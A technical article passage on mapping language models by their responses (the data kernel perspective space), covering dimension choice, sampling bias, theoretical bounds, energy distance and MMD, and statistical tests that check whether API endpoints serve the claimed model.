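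The 2024 paper by Acharyya and colleagues nevertheless uses raw stress for its proofs. It builds on *Continuous Multidimensional Scaling* (Trosset and Priebe, 2024), which extends the criterion from a finite list of objects to a probability distribution over infinitely many. This extension suits proofs in which the collection of models keeps growing. The 2026 paper uses classical scaling, which computes the positions directly from eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and known results bound the effect of noise on them.

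### How many dimensions to keep

A map of *n* models never requires more than *n* − 1 dimensions, and fewer are enough if some models behave alike. In simulations by Acharyya and colleagues, every model had one of four mean response matrices, so three dimensions were always enough, even with 25 models. But estimated averages contain noise, so many of the remaining eigenvalues will be small instead of zero, and the user has to decide which ones to treat as noise.

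One rule is to keep enough dimensions to account for a fixed share of the eigenvalues' sum, such as 80% or 90%. In the three-model example, the first axis accounts for 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, so either threshold would require both axes. Another approach is to plot the eigenvalues in decreasing order, called a scree plot, and look for a large drop or a bend, though analysts often disagree about where the bend is.

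Zhu and Ghodsi (2006) automated this judgement in *Automatic dimensionality selection from the scree plot*. Their method splits the ordered list after position *q* and treats the two parts as samples from normal distributions with different means but the same variance. It then chooses the *q* that makes the observed values most likely, a criterion called the profile likelihood. This is equivalent to minimizing the total squared deviation of the values from their group means.

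Zhu and Ghodsi illustrate the method with the eigenvalues 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1. Splitting after the first, second, third and fourth values gives total squared deviations of 38.75, 2.5, 29.2 and 50, respectively. The total is smallest for the split after the second value, so the method keeps two dimensions.

The method relies on crude assumptions. It treats the values as independent samples, which they can't be once sorted in decreasing order, as Zhu and Ghodsi acknowledge. The method is also ad hoc, like the scree plot it builds on, but it gave sensible results in their tests. For 542 images of the handwritten digit 8, it chose 22 dimensions, while a much slower method that repeatedly shuffles the data chose 20. For noisy photographs of faces, it chose 10. Reconstructions with fewer dimensions lost details such as a smile, and those with more began to reproduce the noise.

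Helm and colleagues use the profile likelihood for the DKPS, but they apply it to the singular values of the distance table *D* (the absolute values of its eigenvalues) rather than to the eigenvalues of *G*. In the three-model example, *D* has three non-zero singular values (2.29, 1.41 and 0.87) even though the models fit exactly in a plane. The method may therefore suggest a different number of dimensions depending on which set of values is used.

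The choice of *d* also affects later analysis. Acharyya and colleagues (2024) warn that a large *d* may make the estimated positions converge more slowly, while a small *d* may approximate the original distances poorly. Published maps often show two dimensions because two are easy to draw. Helm and colleagues, for example, plot only the first two even when their method selects more.

### What the axes mean

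The axes of the map have no fixed meaning. Classical scaling places the origin at the average of the models and aligns the first axis with the direction in which they spread out most. If a different set of models varies mainly in another way, the first axis will reflect that instead. Even for a fixed set, the sign of each axis is arbitrary, because if *v* is an eigenvector of *G*, so is −*v*. Two computers can therefore produce mirror images of the same map.

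An axis can still match a recognisable difference between models. Helm and colleagues mapped their 550 versions of Llama 2, half with a sentence about Fisher's statistics and half with one about his support for eugenics. The first axis clearly separated the two groups because the topic of the sentence was the main difference among the models' responses to questions about Fisher. The algorithm never received the group labels, and the researchers could interpret the axis only because they knew which sentence each model had.

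Rotations and reflections change the coordinates but preserve the distances between models. Conclusions, such as which models are neighbours or whether two groups are separate, should therefore depend on distances. Comparing two maps of the same models requires aligning them first, because otherwise a change in an arbitrary sign could look like a change in every model. Acharyya and colleagues used Procrustes alignment for this in their 2024 experiments.

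### Adding a model to an existing map

When a new model appears, we could recompute the whole map, but this may move every point. Trosset, Tan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data*. Two points lie at −1 and 1 on a horizontal line, and a third is added 9 units above their midpoint. The recomputed one-dimensional map uses the vertical direction as its axis and puts the first two points in the same place. A single unusual model could similarly hide the differences that the original map was meant to show.

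Out-of-sample methods keep the original points where they are relative to one another. Bengio, Paiement and colleagues (2003), in *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering*, developed a general way to place new points without recomputing eigenvectors. For the DKPS, we send the *m* queries to the new model and compute its squared distance *a*ᵢ to each original model. Its coordinate on axis *k* is then

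*y*ₖ = (1/(2*λ*ₖ)) Σᵢ *ψ*ᵢₖ (*s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ),

where *λ*ₖ is the axis's eigenvalue, *ψ*ᵢₖ is model *i*'s coordinate on it, and *s*ᵢ is the mean of model *i*'s row in the original table of squared distances.

Suppose a fourth model answers (0, 1) to the first query and (1, 0) to the second. Its squared distances to A, B and C are 1, 2 and 1. Subtracting these from the row means (1, 2/3 and 1) gives 0, −4/3 and 0. The formula puts the new model at (0, 0.94), which completes a square with the other three, and every distance on the map is correct.

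The formula is a projection, so it loses any difference that the original axes don't cover. A fifth model with the vector (−0.71, −0.71) for both queries is 1.85 away from each of A, B and C, further than any two of them are from each other. But the formula makes this model, the most unusual in the collection, look typical by placing it at (0, 0.24), halfway between A and C and only 0.71 from all three.

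We can detect this from the same distances. The new model's squared distance from the average of the original models is the mean of the *a*ᵢ minus half the mean of the original squared table, or 3.41 − 0.44 = 2.97. The projected point's squared distance from that average is only 0.06. The remaining 2.91 is the squared distance between the model and the plane of the map, so the model lies about 1.71 from that plane. Anyone drawing conclusions from a new model's neighbours should make this check first.

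A second strategy, restricted reconstruction, tries to preserve the new model's overall distance from the rest. Trosset and Priebe (2008), in *The out-of-sample problem for classical multidimensional scaling*, formulated it as minimising a fourth-degree polynomial. In the notation used here, it chooses the position *y* that minimises

2‖*Ψy* − *b*‖² + (‖*y*‖² − *β*)²,

where *b* lists the new model's centred inner products with the original models and *β* is its squared distance from their average. Projection minimises only the first term. For the fifth model, restricted reconstruction gives (0, 1.64), well away from the others. But this position is 1.57 from A and C and 2.11 from B, which wrongly suggests that the model is less like B. A flat map with A, B and C fixed has no point that is 1.85 from all three.

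Trosset and colleagues recommend projection when differences outside the original map don't matter, and restricted reconstruction when they do. The choice matters most when several new models arrive together. Projection places each one separately and ignores the distances between them. In the earlier example, points 9 units above and 9 units below the line would land on the same spot, although they are 18 units apart. Restricted reconstruction can take those distances into account, and Trosset and colleagues have preferred it in their own applications.

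Neither formula applies directly to a map made with raw stress, which has no eigenvectors to project onto. Trosset and colleagues suggest keeping the original points *z*ᵢ fixed and placing the new point at the *y* that minimises Σᵢ (‖*y* − *z*ᵢ‖ − *δ*ᵢ)², where *δ*ᵢ is the new model's distance to model *i*. *High Performance Out-of-sample Embedding Techniques for Multidimensional Scaling* (2021) develops efficient ways to add points to large maps of this kind.

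## How many queries and repeated responses are needed

If we sent the same queries to one model on two occasions, we would get two slightly different response matrices and measure a nonzero distance between the model and itself. Using *m* queries with *r* replicates each requires *m* × *r* responses per model, so a user who can collect only a fixed number of responses has to choose between more queries and more replicates, which reduce different kinds of error.

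### Why noise makes models look further apart

Take one query and two models whose true average vectors are *μ*₁ and *μ*₂. The measured averages are *x̄*₁ = *μ*₁ + *e*₁ and *x̄*₂ = *μ*₂ + *e*₂, where the errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and have mean zero. Let *γ* be a model's response variance, the expected squared distance between a single response and the model's true average. Averaging *r* independent responses divides this variance by *r*, so the expected value of ‖*e*₁‖² is *γ*₁/*r*. When we expand ‖*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂‖², the cross terms average out to zero and leave

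E‖*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂‖² = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂)/*r*,

where E stands for the expected value. The last term is the sampling bias. It is never negative, so noise inflates squared distances on average. The squared mean discrepancy over *m* queries is the average of *m* such expressions, and its bias is the average of their biases. Adding queries therefore does nothing to remove it.

The size of the bias is easy to work out for embeddings of length 1. The expected inner product of two independent responses from the same model is then ‖*μ*‖², and *γ* = 1 − ‖*μ*‖². In other words, *γ* is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two responses to the same query. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured an average similarity of 0.821 for 42 models that each responded 20 times to 30 open-ended prompts at temperature 1. This gives *γ* = 0.179. Two separate sets of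 responses from such a model have an expected squared distance of 0.358/*r*, and the square root of that is the model's typical distance from itself:

| Replicates *r* | Distance from itself |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

The true distance is zero in every row. Newer models are about as variable. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.805 when 15 recent models were asked for metaphors, which would raise the first entry to 0.62. For comparison, the paper's median similarity for responses to the same prompt that express different ideas was about 0.70, a distance of 0.77.

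The bias would matter less if it were the same for every pair, because the order of the distances would not change. But some models are much more variable than others. Jiang and colleagues also published average similarities within and between models for 100 prompts, from which we can calculate the distances that different values of *r* would give:

| Pair of models | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 | Without bias |
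|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With one response per query, the two small Llama models look slightly further apart than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from different companies. The Llama models' responses to the same query vary a lot, and one response per query is not enough to separate that variation from a difference between the models. Without the bias this causes, the Llama models are only half as far apart.

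### What the bias does to the map

If all models have the same variance *γ*, the bias adds 2*γ*/*r* to every squared distance between different models. After double-centring, this increases each of the *n* − 1 eigenvalues by *γ*/*r* but does not change the eigenvectors, so the map keeps its axes and stretches slightly along each. The scree plot changes more, because eigenvalues that should be zero are now near *γ*/*r*. An axis is hard to distinguish from noise unless its eigenvalue is clearly above this value. When the variances differ, the more variable models also move away from the rest.

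With at least two replicates per query, one can estimate the bias and subtract it. The inner product of two replicates, averaged over the queries, estimates the average of ‖*μ*‖² and therefore of *γ*. With a budget of 1,000 responses per model and *γ* = 0.179, the expected bias in the squared distance is 0.358 for 1,000 queries with one replicate, 0.179 for 500 queries with two, and 0.036 for 100 queries with ten. Only the first design does not allow the correction. The correction has a small drawback, since the corrected squared distance between two nearly identical models can be negative, and the corrected table may no longer match any arrangement of points.

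### What the consistency theorems guarantee

In 2024, Acharyya and colleagues proved that the estimated map approaches the true one as the number of replicates grows. If the models and queries are fixed, it is enough for *r* to increase without limit. If the number of queries or models grows as well, their theorems also require that, for every model *i*,

(1/*m*) Σⱼ *γ*ᵢⱼ / *r* → 0,

where *γ*ᵢⱼ is the variance of model *i*'s responses to query *j*. The average variance must therefore grow more slowly than *r*. Embeddings of length 1 always meet this condition, because their variance cannot exceed 1. For them, *m* and *n* can grow as fast as we like, provided that *r* keeps growing too. The theorems with a growing query set also assume that the true distances between models settle down to fixed values.

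The convergence holds only up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift of the whole map) and only along a subsequence, an infinite selection of the values of *r*. The 2024 paper uses raw stress, which can have several best maps, so the estimated map may keep switching between them as *r* increases. But there is always a subsequence along which the distances converge to those of a single best map.

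Acharyya and colleagues describe consistency as a minimum requirement. A user cannot tell from consistency alone whether 10 replicates are enough or 10,000 are needed.

### The trouble with dividing by *m*

The theorems for a growing query set have a more serious problem. They define the mean discrepancy as ‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ₕ‖/*m*, and for bounded embeddings this shrinks to nothing. If every response vector has length at most 1:

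1. Two models' averages for a query differ by at most 2, so ‖*X*ᵢ − *X*ₕ‖² ≤ 4*m*.
2. The mean discrepancy is therefore at most 2√*m*/*m* = 2/√*m*.
3. As *m* grows, 2/√*m* goes to zero for every pair of models.

The true map then collapses to a single point. The estimated map converges to that point, but the map of any other collection of models would too. Even one replicate would be enough, because the measured distances shrink to zero along with the true ones.

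Dividing by √*m* fixes this. The distance is then at most 2 for any number of queries, and if the queries are random draws from a fixed population, the squared distance converges to the population average. The 2024 condition on the variances is still sufficient, so the argument needs no new assumption about the noise. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean *a* exceeds *b* with probability at most *a*/*b*. After division by √*m*, a model's measured response matrix is therefore more than a distance *t* from the true one with probability at most the average variance divided by *rt*². This bound goes to zero exactly when the 2024 condition holds.

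The 2026 paper on concentration bounds divides by √*m*. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* divides each pair's entry by the total weight of the query comparisons used to compute it, so models remain comparable even if they answered different numbers of queries.

### A bound for finite samples

A concentration bound limits the error for particular values of *n*, *m* and *r*, with a stated probability. Acharyya and colleagues, in the June 2026 version of their paper, first bound the error in the double-centred table. If *G* is the true table and *Ĝ* is the one computed from measured distances, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−*cn*),

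‖*Ĝ* − *G*‖ ≤ *ε*, where *ε* = 2*LωC*√*Γ* · *n*/√(*mr*) + *Γ*/*r*.

Here ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, and the constants have these meanings:

- *Γ* is an upper limit on the response variance *γ* for every model and query.
- *L* is an upper limit on the length of the vector that holds a model's averaged responses.
- *ω* measures how slowly the probability of large errors falls off once we have rescaled the noise to unit variance. It is 1 for normally distributed noise.
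- *C* comes from an earlier theorem about random kernel matrices. The proof does not give its value. The constant *c* in the probability equals 1/(*C* − 1)².

The first term of *ε* covers random scatter. The second is the sampling bias again, the same *γ*/*r* that raises the eigenvalues.

The second theorem turns this into a bound on the positions. It assumes that the true map has exactly *d* dimensions and that *ε* is less than half of *λ*_d, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of *G*. Then, with probability at least 1 − 13e^(−*cn*), some rotation or reflection *W* satisfies

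‖*Ψ̂W* − *Ψ*‖ ≤ (2 + √2 + 5√2*d* + 4*d*√*κ*) · *ε*/√*λ*_d,

where *Ψ̂* and *Ψ* hold the estimated and true positions and *κ* is the largest eigenvalue divided by *λ*_d. A small *λ*_d means that the models barely differ along one of the axes. Noise can easily hide such an axis, so the bound is then large.

Acharyya and colleagues conclude from the factor *n*/√(*mr*) that, with a fixed query set, it is enough for *r* to grow faster than *n*². Their own results show that fewer responses are enough when the models fall into a fixed number of groups, each with a stable share of the collection, as would happen if developers kept fine-tuning the same few base models. In that case, they show that *λ*_d grows in proportion to *n*. Dividing by √*λ*_d then reduces the leading term to the order of √(*n*/(*mr*)), so *mr* only needs to grow faster than *n*. For 100 models and two queries, this lowers the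 threshold for *r* from *n*² = 10,000 to *n*/*m* = 50, before constants.

A numerical bound would also give a test of whether two models have the same perspective. If every estimated position is within a distance *t* of the true one, any two models whose estimates are more than 2*t* apart must have different perspectives.

### The bound in two experiments

Acharyya and colleagues compared the bound with actual errors in two experiments, both with only two queries. In the first, they used random vectors of 75 numbers instead of embedded responses. They ran the simulation 100 times for each number of models, with *r* equal to *n* to the power 2.25, rounded down.

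The second experiment used Google's gemma-2-2b-it. Its two queries were about how outliers affect statistical results and what role education plays in social mobility. The researchers collected 5,623 responses per model and query and treated their average as the truth. They then drew *r* responses from this pool with replacement, where *r* was *n* to the power 2.75, rounded down.

| Experiment | Models *n* | Replicates *r* | Error | Bound |
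|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 | 37 | 0.235 | 1.590 |
| Simulation | 10 | 177 | 0.190 | 0.774 |
| Simulation | 25 | 1,397 | 0.149 | 0.376 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 8 | 304 | 0.0133 | 0.1054 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0094 | 0.0255 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 24 | 6,245 | 0.0069 | 0.0146 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 35 | 17,627 | 0.0064 | 0.0101 |

The error was below the bound in every run, and Acharyya and colleagues call the bound sharp, but they set *C* to 0.0005 by hand for the simulation. That value is inconsistent with the proof, where *C* is 1 plus a positive constant from the earlier theorem. Even with *C* = 1, the leading term would be 2,000 times larger, and the bound for 25 simulated models would rise from 0.376 to more than 700. Part of that excess comes from *L*, which they set to 150 although about 17 would have been enough. With the smaller *L*, the bound would still be over 80, compared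 with an actual error of 0.149.

The experiments therefore show that the error falls as *r* grows, but they don't show that the theorem gives useful numbers. They also used far more replicates than is normal in practice. With 35 models, each average used about three times as many draws as there were responses in the pool.

One way to check whether *r* is large enough is to split each model's replicates into two halves and map the halves as if they were separate models. The distance between two halves of the same model shows how much of a typical distance between models is noise, although it overstates the noise in the full average, which uses twice as many responses.

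### Whether more queries help

Whether doubling the number of queries *m* helps as much as doubling the number of replicates *r* depends on how *L* is defined. Acharyya and colleagues conclude in their discussion that it does, because the bound contains *n*/√(*mr*). But the paper's formal assumption applies *L* to the plain concatenation of a model's averaged responses. If each average has length close to 1, the concatenation of *m* of them has length close to √*m*, so *L* grows like √*m* and cancels the √*m* in the denominator. Extra queries then don't tighten the bound unless the embeddings shrink as *m* grows.

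The proof avoids this by first dividing the concatenated vector by √*m*. *L* then only has to bound the length of a single response, and the leading term falls as *m* grows. Once we change the assumption to match the proof, the claim is correct for random scatter, but not for the bias term *Γ*/*r*, which stays the same however many queries we add.

With *r* fixed, more queries do not increase the error per query, although Acharyya and colleagues also worry that they make the response matrix a poorer estimate. The matrix has more rows to estimate, so its total squared error grows with *m*, but the mean discrepancy divides that error by *m*.

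In the 2024 experiments, adding queries seemed to help more than adding replicates, which are repeated responses to the same query. One experiment compared versions of Llama 3 8B that had different sentences about Fisher placed before their queries. The researchers built a reference map from all 174 questions about Fisher and all 50 replicates, then measured how far maps built from smaller samples were from it. For the same number of responses, adding queries often reduced this distance more than adding replicates did.

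Two features of this comparison favour adding queries over adding replicates. First, the reference map uses all 174 questions, so a map from 20 of them differs from it partly because of which 20 were sampled, and more replicates cannot correct that. Second, the paper's definition divides by *m*, which makes a map from 44 queries about twice as large as one from 174, and the alignment step rotates maps but does not rescale them. If the experiments followed that definition, some of the apparent benefit of extra queries came from the maps' sizes becoming more alike.

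The first of these is still a good reason to add queries when they are a sample from a larger population, such as everything users might ask about Fisher. Two replicates per query are then enough to correct the bias, and the rest of the budget can go to new queries. If the queries are a short fixed list, such as ten questions a regulator requires, only replicates can reduce the error.

### One response per query, and temperature zero

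Applied work often has only one response per query, because stored benchmark results usually contain a single response to each question and someone who analyses them later may no longer be able to query the models. For unit vectors, the squared mean discrepancy at *r* = 1 is 2 minus twice the average similarity between the two models' responses. The calculation ignores how similar each model's own responses are to one another. With many queries, this number can be very stable and still be biased, as it was for the two Llama models. The number is most reliable when the models have similar variances, for example when they are versions of one base model at the same temperature.

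In the idealised setting where temperature zero gives each query one fixed response, the sampling bias disappears. But the resulting distance describes how the models behave at temperature zero, which can be very different from how they behave when they sample. Suppose the only possible responses are "yes", with the vector (1, 0), and "no", with the vector (0, 1):

| Probability of "yes" in the two models | Distance at temperature 1 | Distance at temperature 0 |
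|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| 60% and 99% | 0.55 | 0 |

The first pair behaves almost identically under sampling but gives opposite responses at temperature zero. The second pair gives the same response at temperature zero, even though one model says "no" in 40% of sampled conversations. An auditor who wants to know what users see should sample at the deployed product's temperature and collect repeated responses to each query.

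### Synthetic translations

*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* applies the method to model-generated training data. A machine translation system translated 1,000 English sentences into Zulu ten times. Each pass counts as a separate model with *r* = 1, and the human translations count as an eleventh. The ten passes come from one system, so the true distance between any two of them is zero.

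The map's first axis separated the human translations from the machine's, and the next two showed the scatter among the ten passes. This pattern is expected from the sampling bias, since copies of one noisy model spread out in every available direction. The variance was higher for short sentences and increased with temperature. The researchers also mapped the system's ten highest-ranked translations from a single pass. These were more scattered, and the lower-ranked ones tended to lie further from the repeated translations.

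The main text contains no new theorem giving the concrete statistical guarantees for the quality of generated data promised in the abstract. It relies on the 2024 consistency result, which requires *r* to grow without limit, but the mapped translations have one replicate each. The researchers leave to future work whether a position on the map predicts how well a model trained on that data will perform, which is the question that matters most to someone generating training data.

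## Comparing whole distributions of responses instead of averages

More replicates give a better estimate of a model's average response, but they can't reveal a difference that averaging removes, like the one between models D and E in the earlier example. For a simpler case, suppose one model answers a question "yes" (+1) or "no" (−1) with equal probability, and another always answers "partly" (0). Both averages are 0, so the mean discrepancy is also 0.

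When all embeddings have length 1, a model with varying responses can't have the same average as a model with one fixed response, because the average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1. But two models with varying responses can still have the same average. If one model's embeddings point north or south with equal probability, and another's point east or west with equal probability, both averages are the zero vector.

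### Energy distance

The energy distance measures how far apart individual responses are, instead of averaging the responses first. Let *X* and *X*′ be independent responses to a query from one model, and *Y* and *Y*′ independent responses from another. The energy distance is

2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖.

The first term is twice the average distance between responses from different models, and the other two subtract the variation within each model. In the example, |*X* − *Y*| is always 1. Two coin-flip answers are 0 or 2 apart with equal probability, so |*X* − *X*′| averages 1, and |*Y* − *Y*′| is always 0. The energy distance is therefore 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

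The energy distance is never negative and is positive whenever the two distributions differ (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013, *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*). This requires the average distances to be finite, which they always are for embeddings of bounded length.

The result depends on not squaring the distances. If we replace every ‖·‖ in the formula with ‖·‖², the variation cancels and leaves twice the squared distance between the averages. We can also raise ‖·‖ to any power *q* between 0 and 2. The example then gives 2 − 2^(*q*−1), which is 1.37 for *q* = 1/3 and 1 for *q* = 1, compared with 0 in the squared case, *q* = 2. In simulations by Sejdinovic and colleagues, larger powers were better at detecting a shift in the mean and smaller ones at detecting fine-grained differences.

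### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) keeps the averaging but applies it to richer vectors. A kernel *k* implicitly assigns a vector to every response, and the MMD is the distance between the two models' average assigned vectors. Its square is

MMD² = E*k*(*X*, *X*′) + E*k*(*Y*, *Y*′) − 2E*k*(*X*, *Y*).

If *k* is the ordinary inner product, the assigned vector is the embedded response itself, and the MMD on one query equals the mean discrepancy. The kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + *x*²*y*² assigns the vector (*x*, *x*²) to the number *x*. The coin-flip model's average vector is (0, 1) and the "partly" model's is (0, 0), so the MMD is 1. With this kernel, the MMD is still 0 for two different distributions that have the same mean and the same mean square.

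A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) gives conditions for this. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/(2*σ*²)) is characteristic for every width *σ*. More generally, a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on *x* − *y* is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform, which breaks it down into waves, has some weight in every range of frequencies.

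Even with a characteristic kernel, a finite sample may be too small to distinguish two different distributions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the MMD between distributions that differ only in very fine detail can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The energy distance is a form of MMD. Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that it equals 2MMD² for the kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) = ½(‖*x*‖ + ‖*y*‖ − ‖*x* − *y*‖). In the example, this kernel is 1 for two "yes" answers or two "no" answers and 0 for every other pair. MMD² is therefore ½, and the energy distance is 1, as before. Neither the energy distance nor MMD with another kernel is always better. In the simulations, MMD with a Gaussian kernel was much better than the energy distance at detecting a difference in variance, but performed similarly when the means differed.

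### Estimates from replicates

To estimate either quantity from *r* replicates per model, we replace each expected value with an average over pairs of responses. Averages within a model should exclude pairs that match a response with itself. Those pairs have distance zero, so including them underestimates the model's variability and inflates the energy distance by (E‖*X* − *X*′‖ + E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖)/*r* on average.

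Suppose four replicates from the coin-flip model are "yes", "yes", "yes" and "no". Three of the six pairs are 2 apart, so the average distance within the model is 1. The estimated energy distance from the "partly" model is 2 − 1 = 1. Including the self-pairs would give 1.25.

With one replicate there are no pairs within a model, so we can compute only 2‖*x* − *y*‖. This is always 2 between the coin-flip model and the "partly" model. Between two copies of the coin-flip model, it is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its average is also 2. The energy distance therefore helps little with stored benchmark results that contain one sampled response per question.

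Two replicates are again enough to remove the bias, but the estimate is then very noisy if there are few queries. The energy distance also takes more computation than the mean discrepancy. For 100 models, 100 queries and 10 replicates, the mean discrepancy requires comparing 495,000 pairs of averages, while the energy distance requires comparing 49.5 million pairs of responses from different models.

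### Why the map still works

To use these distances in the DKPS, we replace the squared distance between averages on each query with the energy distance or MMD², then average over the queries. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. If we add a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", the energy distances for the single question are:

| | Yes | No | Coin-flip | Partly |
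|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| No | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Coin-flip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These entries are squared distances, and classical scaling reproduces them exactly. It places the "yes" model at (1, 0), the "no" model at (−1, 0), the coin-flip model at (0, 0) and the "partly" model at (0, 1), apart from a shift of the whole map. The mean discrepancy would put all four models on a line, with the coin-flip and "partly" models at the same point.

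Classical scaling can reproduce the table because energy distances are of negative type. For a table of values *ρ*ᵢₕ, this means that, for all weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that add up to zero,

Σᵢ Σₕ *a*ᵢ*a*ₕ*ρ*ᵢₕ ≤ 0.

The algorithm requires this inequality. For any list of weights *b*, double-centring gives *b*ᵀ*Gb* = −½ Σᵢ Σₕ *a*ᵢ*a*ₕ*ρ*ᵢₕ, where *a* is *b* minus its average. The weights in *a* add up to zero, so by the inequality *b*ᵀ*Gb* is never negative, which means *G* has no negative eigenvalues. If the inequality holds for every query, it also holds for the average over queries.

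Some reasonable distances don't have this property once squared. Suppose four models have the responses (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we measure distance by adding the absolute differences between coordinates. The model at zero is 1 away from each of the others, which are 2 away from one another. No set of points in Euclidean space has these distances, because the model at zero would have to be the midpoint of every pair of the others. With weights of −3, 1, 1 and 1, the sum for the squared distances is 6, which violates the inequality.

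The guarantee applies to exact distributions, not to estimates with the bias removed.

Switching to the energy distance changes the map even at temperature zero, when every model has one fixed response per query. The squared distance on a query becomes 2‖*x* − *y*‖ instead of ‖*x* − *y*‖², which gives small differences more weight. The models that always answer "yes", "partly" and "no" lie on a line under the mean discrepancy but form a right triangle under the energy distance.

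With several queries, switching from the mean discrepancy to the energy distance can also change which model is nearest. Suppose model B differs from A by 1 on one of 100 queries, while model C differs from A by 0.05 on all of them. The squared differences add up to 1 for B and 0.25 for C, so C is closer to A under the mean discrepancy. The energy distances add up to 2 for B and 10 for C, so B is closer under that measure.

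Checking which formula a study used is therefore important. In their 2026 paper on classification, Helm and colleagues say their audits use the energy distance, but an appendix gives the main choice as the squared Euclidean distance. At temperature zero, that is the ordinary mean discrepancy.

Helm and colleagues (2024) expected maps based on averages to be suboptimal for predicting properties that don't depend on the average response. They did not expect richer distances to be better for every task, partly because they require more computation.

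### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and some cut costs by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the MMD into a test of whether an endpoint's responses have the same distribution as those of the published weights:

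1. Sample responses to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Estimate MMD² between the two samples.
3. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples from the trusted copy. If extra samples are unavailable, shuffle the original responses between the two groups instead.
4. Compute the p-value, the share of repeated values at least as large as the actual one.

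The test rejects equality when the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. That level is also the false-alarm rate. The test's power is the probability that it rejects equality when the distributions differ.

Gao and colleagues worked directly with text instead of embeddings. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. The MMD with this kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so the kernel isn't characteristic. Suppose one model is equally likely to write "good dog" or "bad cat", and another is equally likely to write "good cat" or "bad dog". The token frequencies at each position are identical, so the MMD is zero.

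They accepted this weakness because kernels that detect every difference can need far more data. One such kernel scores 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, but long sampled responses are rarely identical. In simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts, responses of up to 50 tokens and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the Hamming kernel was the most powerful overall. Its median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later.)

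Power varied widely between models, as these results at the 0.05 level show:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

For Gemma with 8-bit weights, the test rejected no more often than it did when nothing had changed.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that served four Llama models. They counted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as faithful and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Together.ai passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass did not prove that a provider served the original weights. The paper discloses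 that co-author Liang co-founded Together.ai. Providers can change what they serve at any time, so these results may no longer hold.

### Later audits and partial substitution

Later work has confirmed that light quantization is hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each API response among responses from the genuine model and checking whether the ranks are uniformly distributed. The test beat an MMD test in three of four settings with quantized models. No method worked reliably in two other settings, which used 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

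The MMD test can also use a developer's official API as the reference, so it works for models with secret weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the responses sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the sampled responses.

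A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is much harder to detect with an average. If a share *s* of responses comes from the substitute, the average assigned vector moves only a fraction *s* of the way towards the substitute's average. MMD² is then *s*² times its value for a full replacement, so substituting 10% of responses gives only 1% of that value.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem along with the opposite one, false alarms about honest providers. Providers often choose their own temperature, default instructions and penalties for repetition, all of which change the distribution of responses without any substitution. The audit therefore compares an endpoint with a whole range of legitimate configurations:

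1. Run the genuine model on each returned response and compute how improbable its tokens are, compared with what the model would normally produce. Express the excess in standard deviations.
2. Choose the temperature at which these scores are centred on zero across the whole batch. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. Count the responses that still score above 3, and flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold calibrated on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

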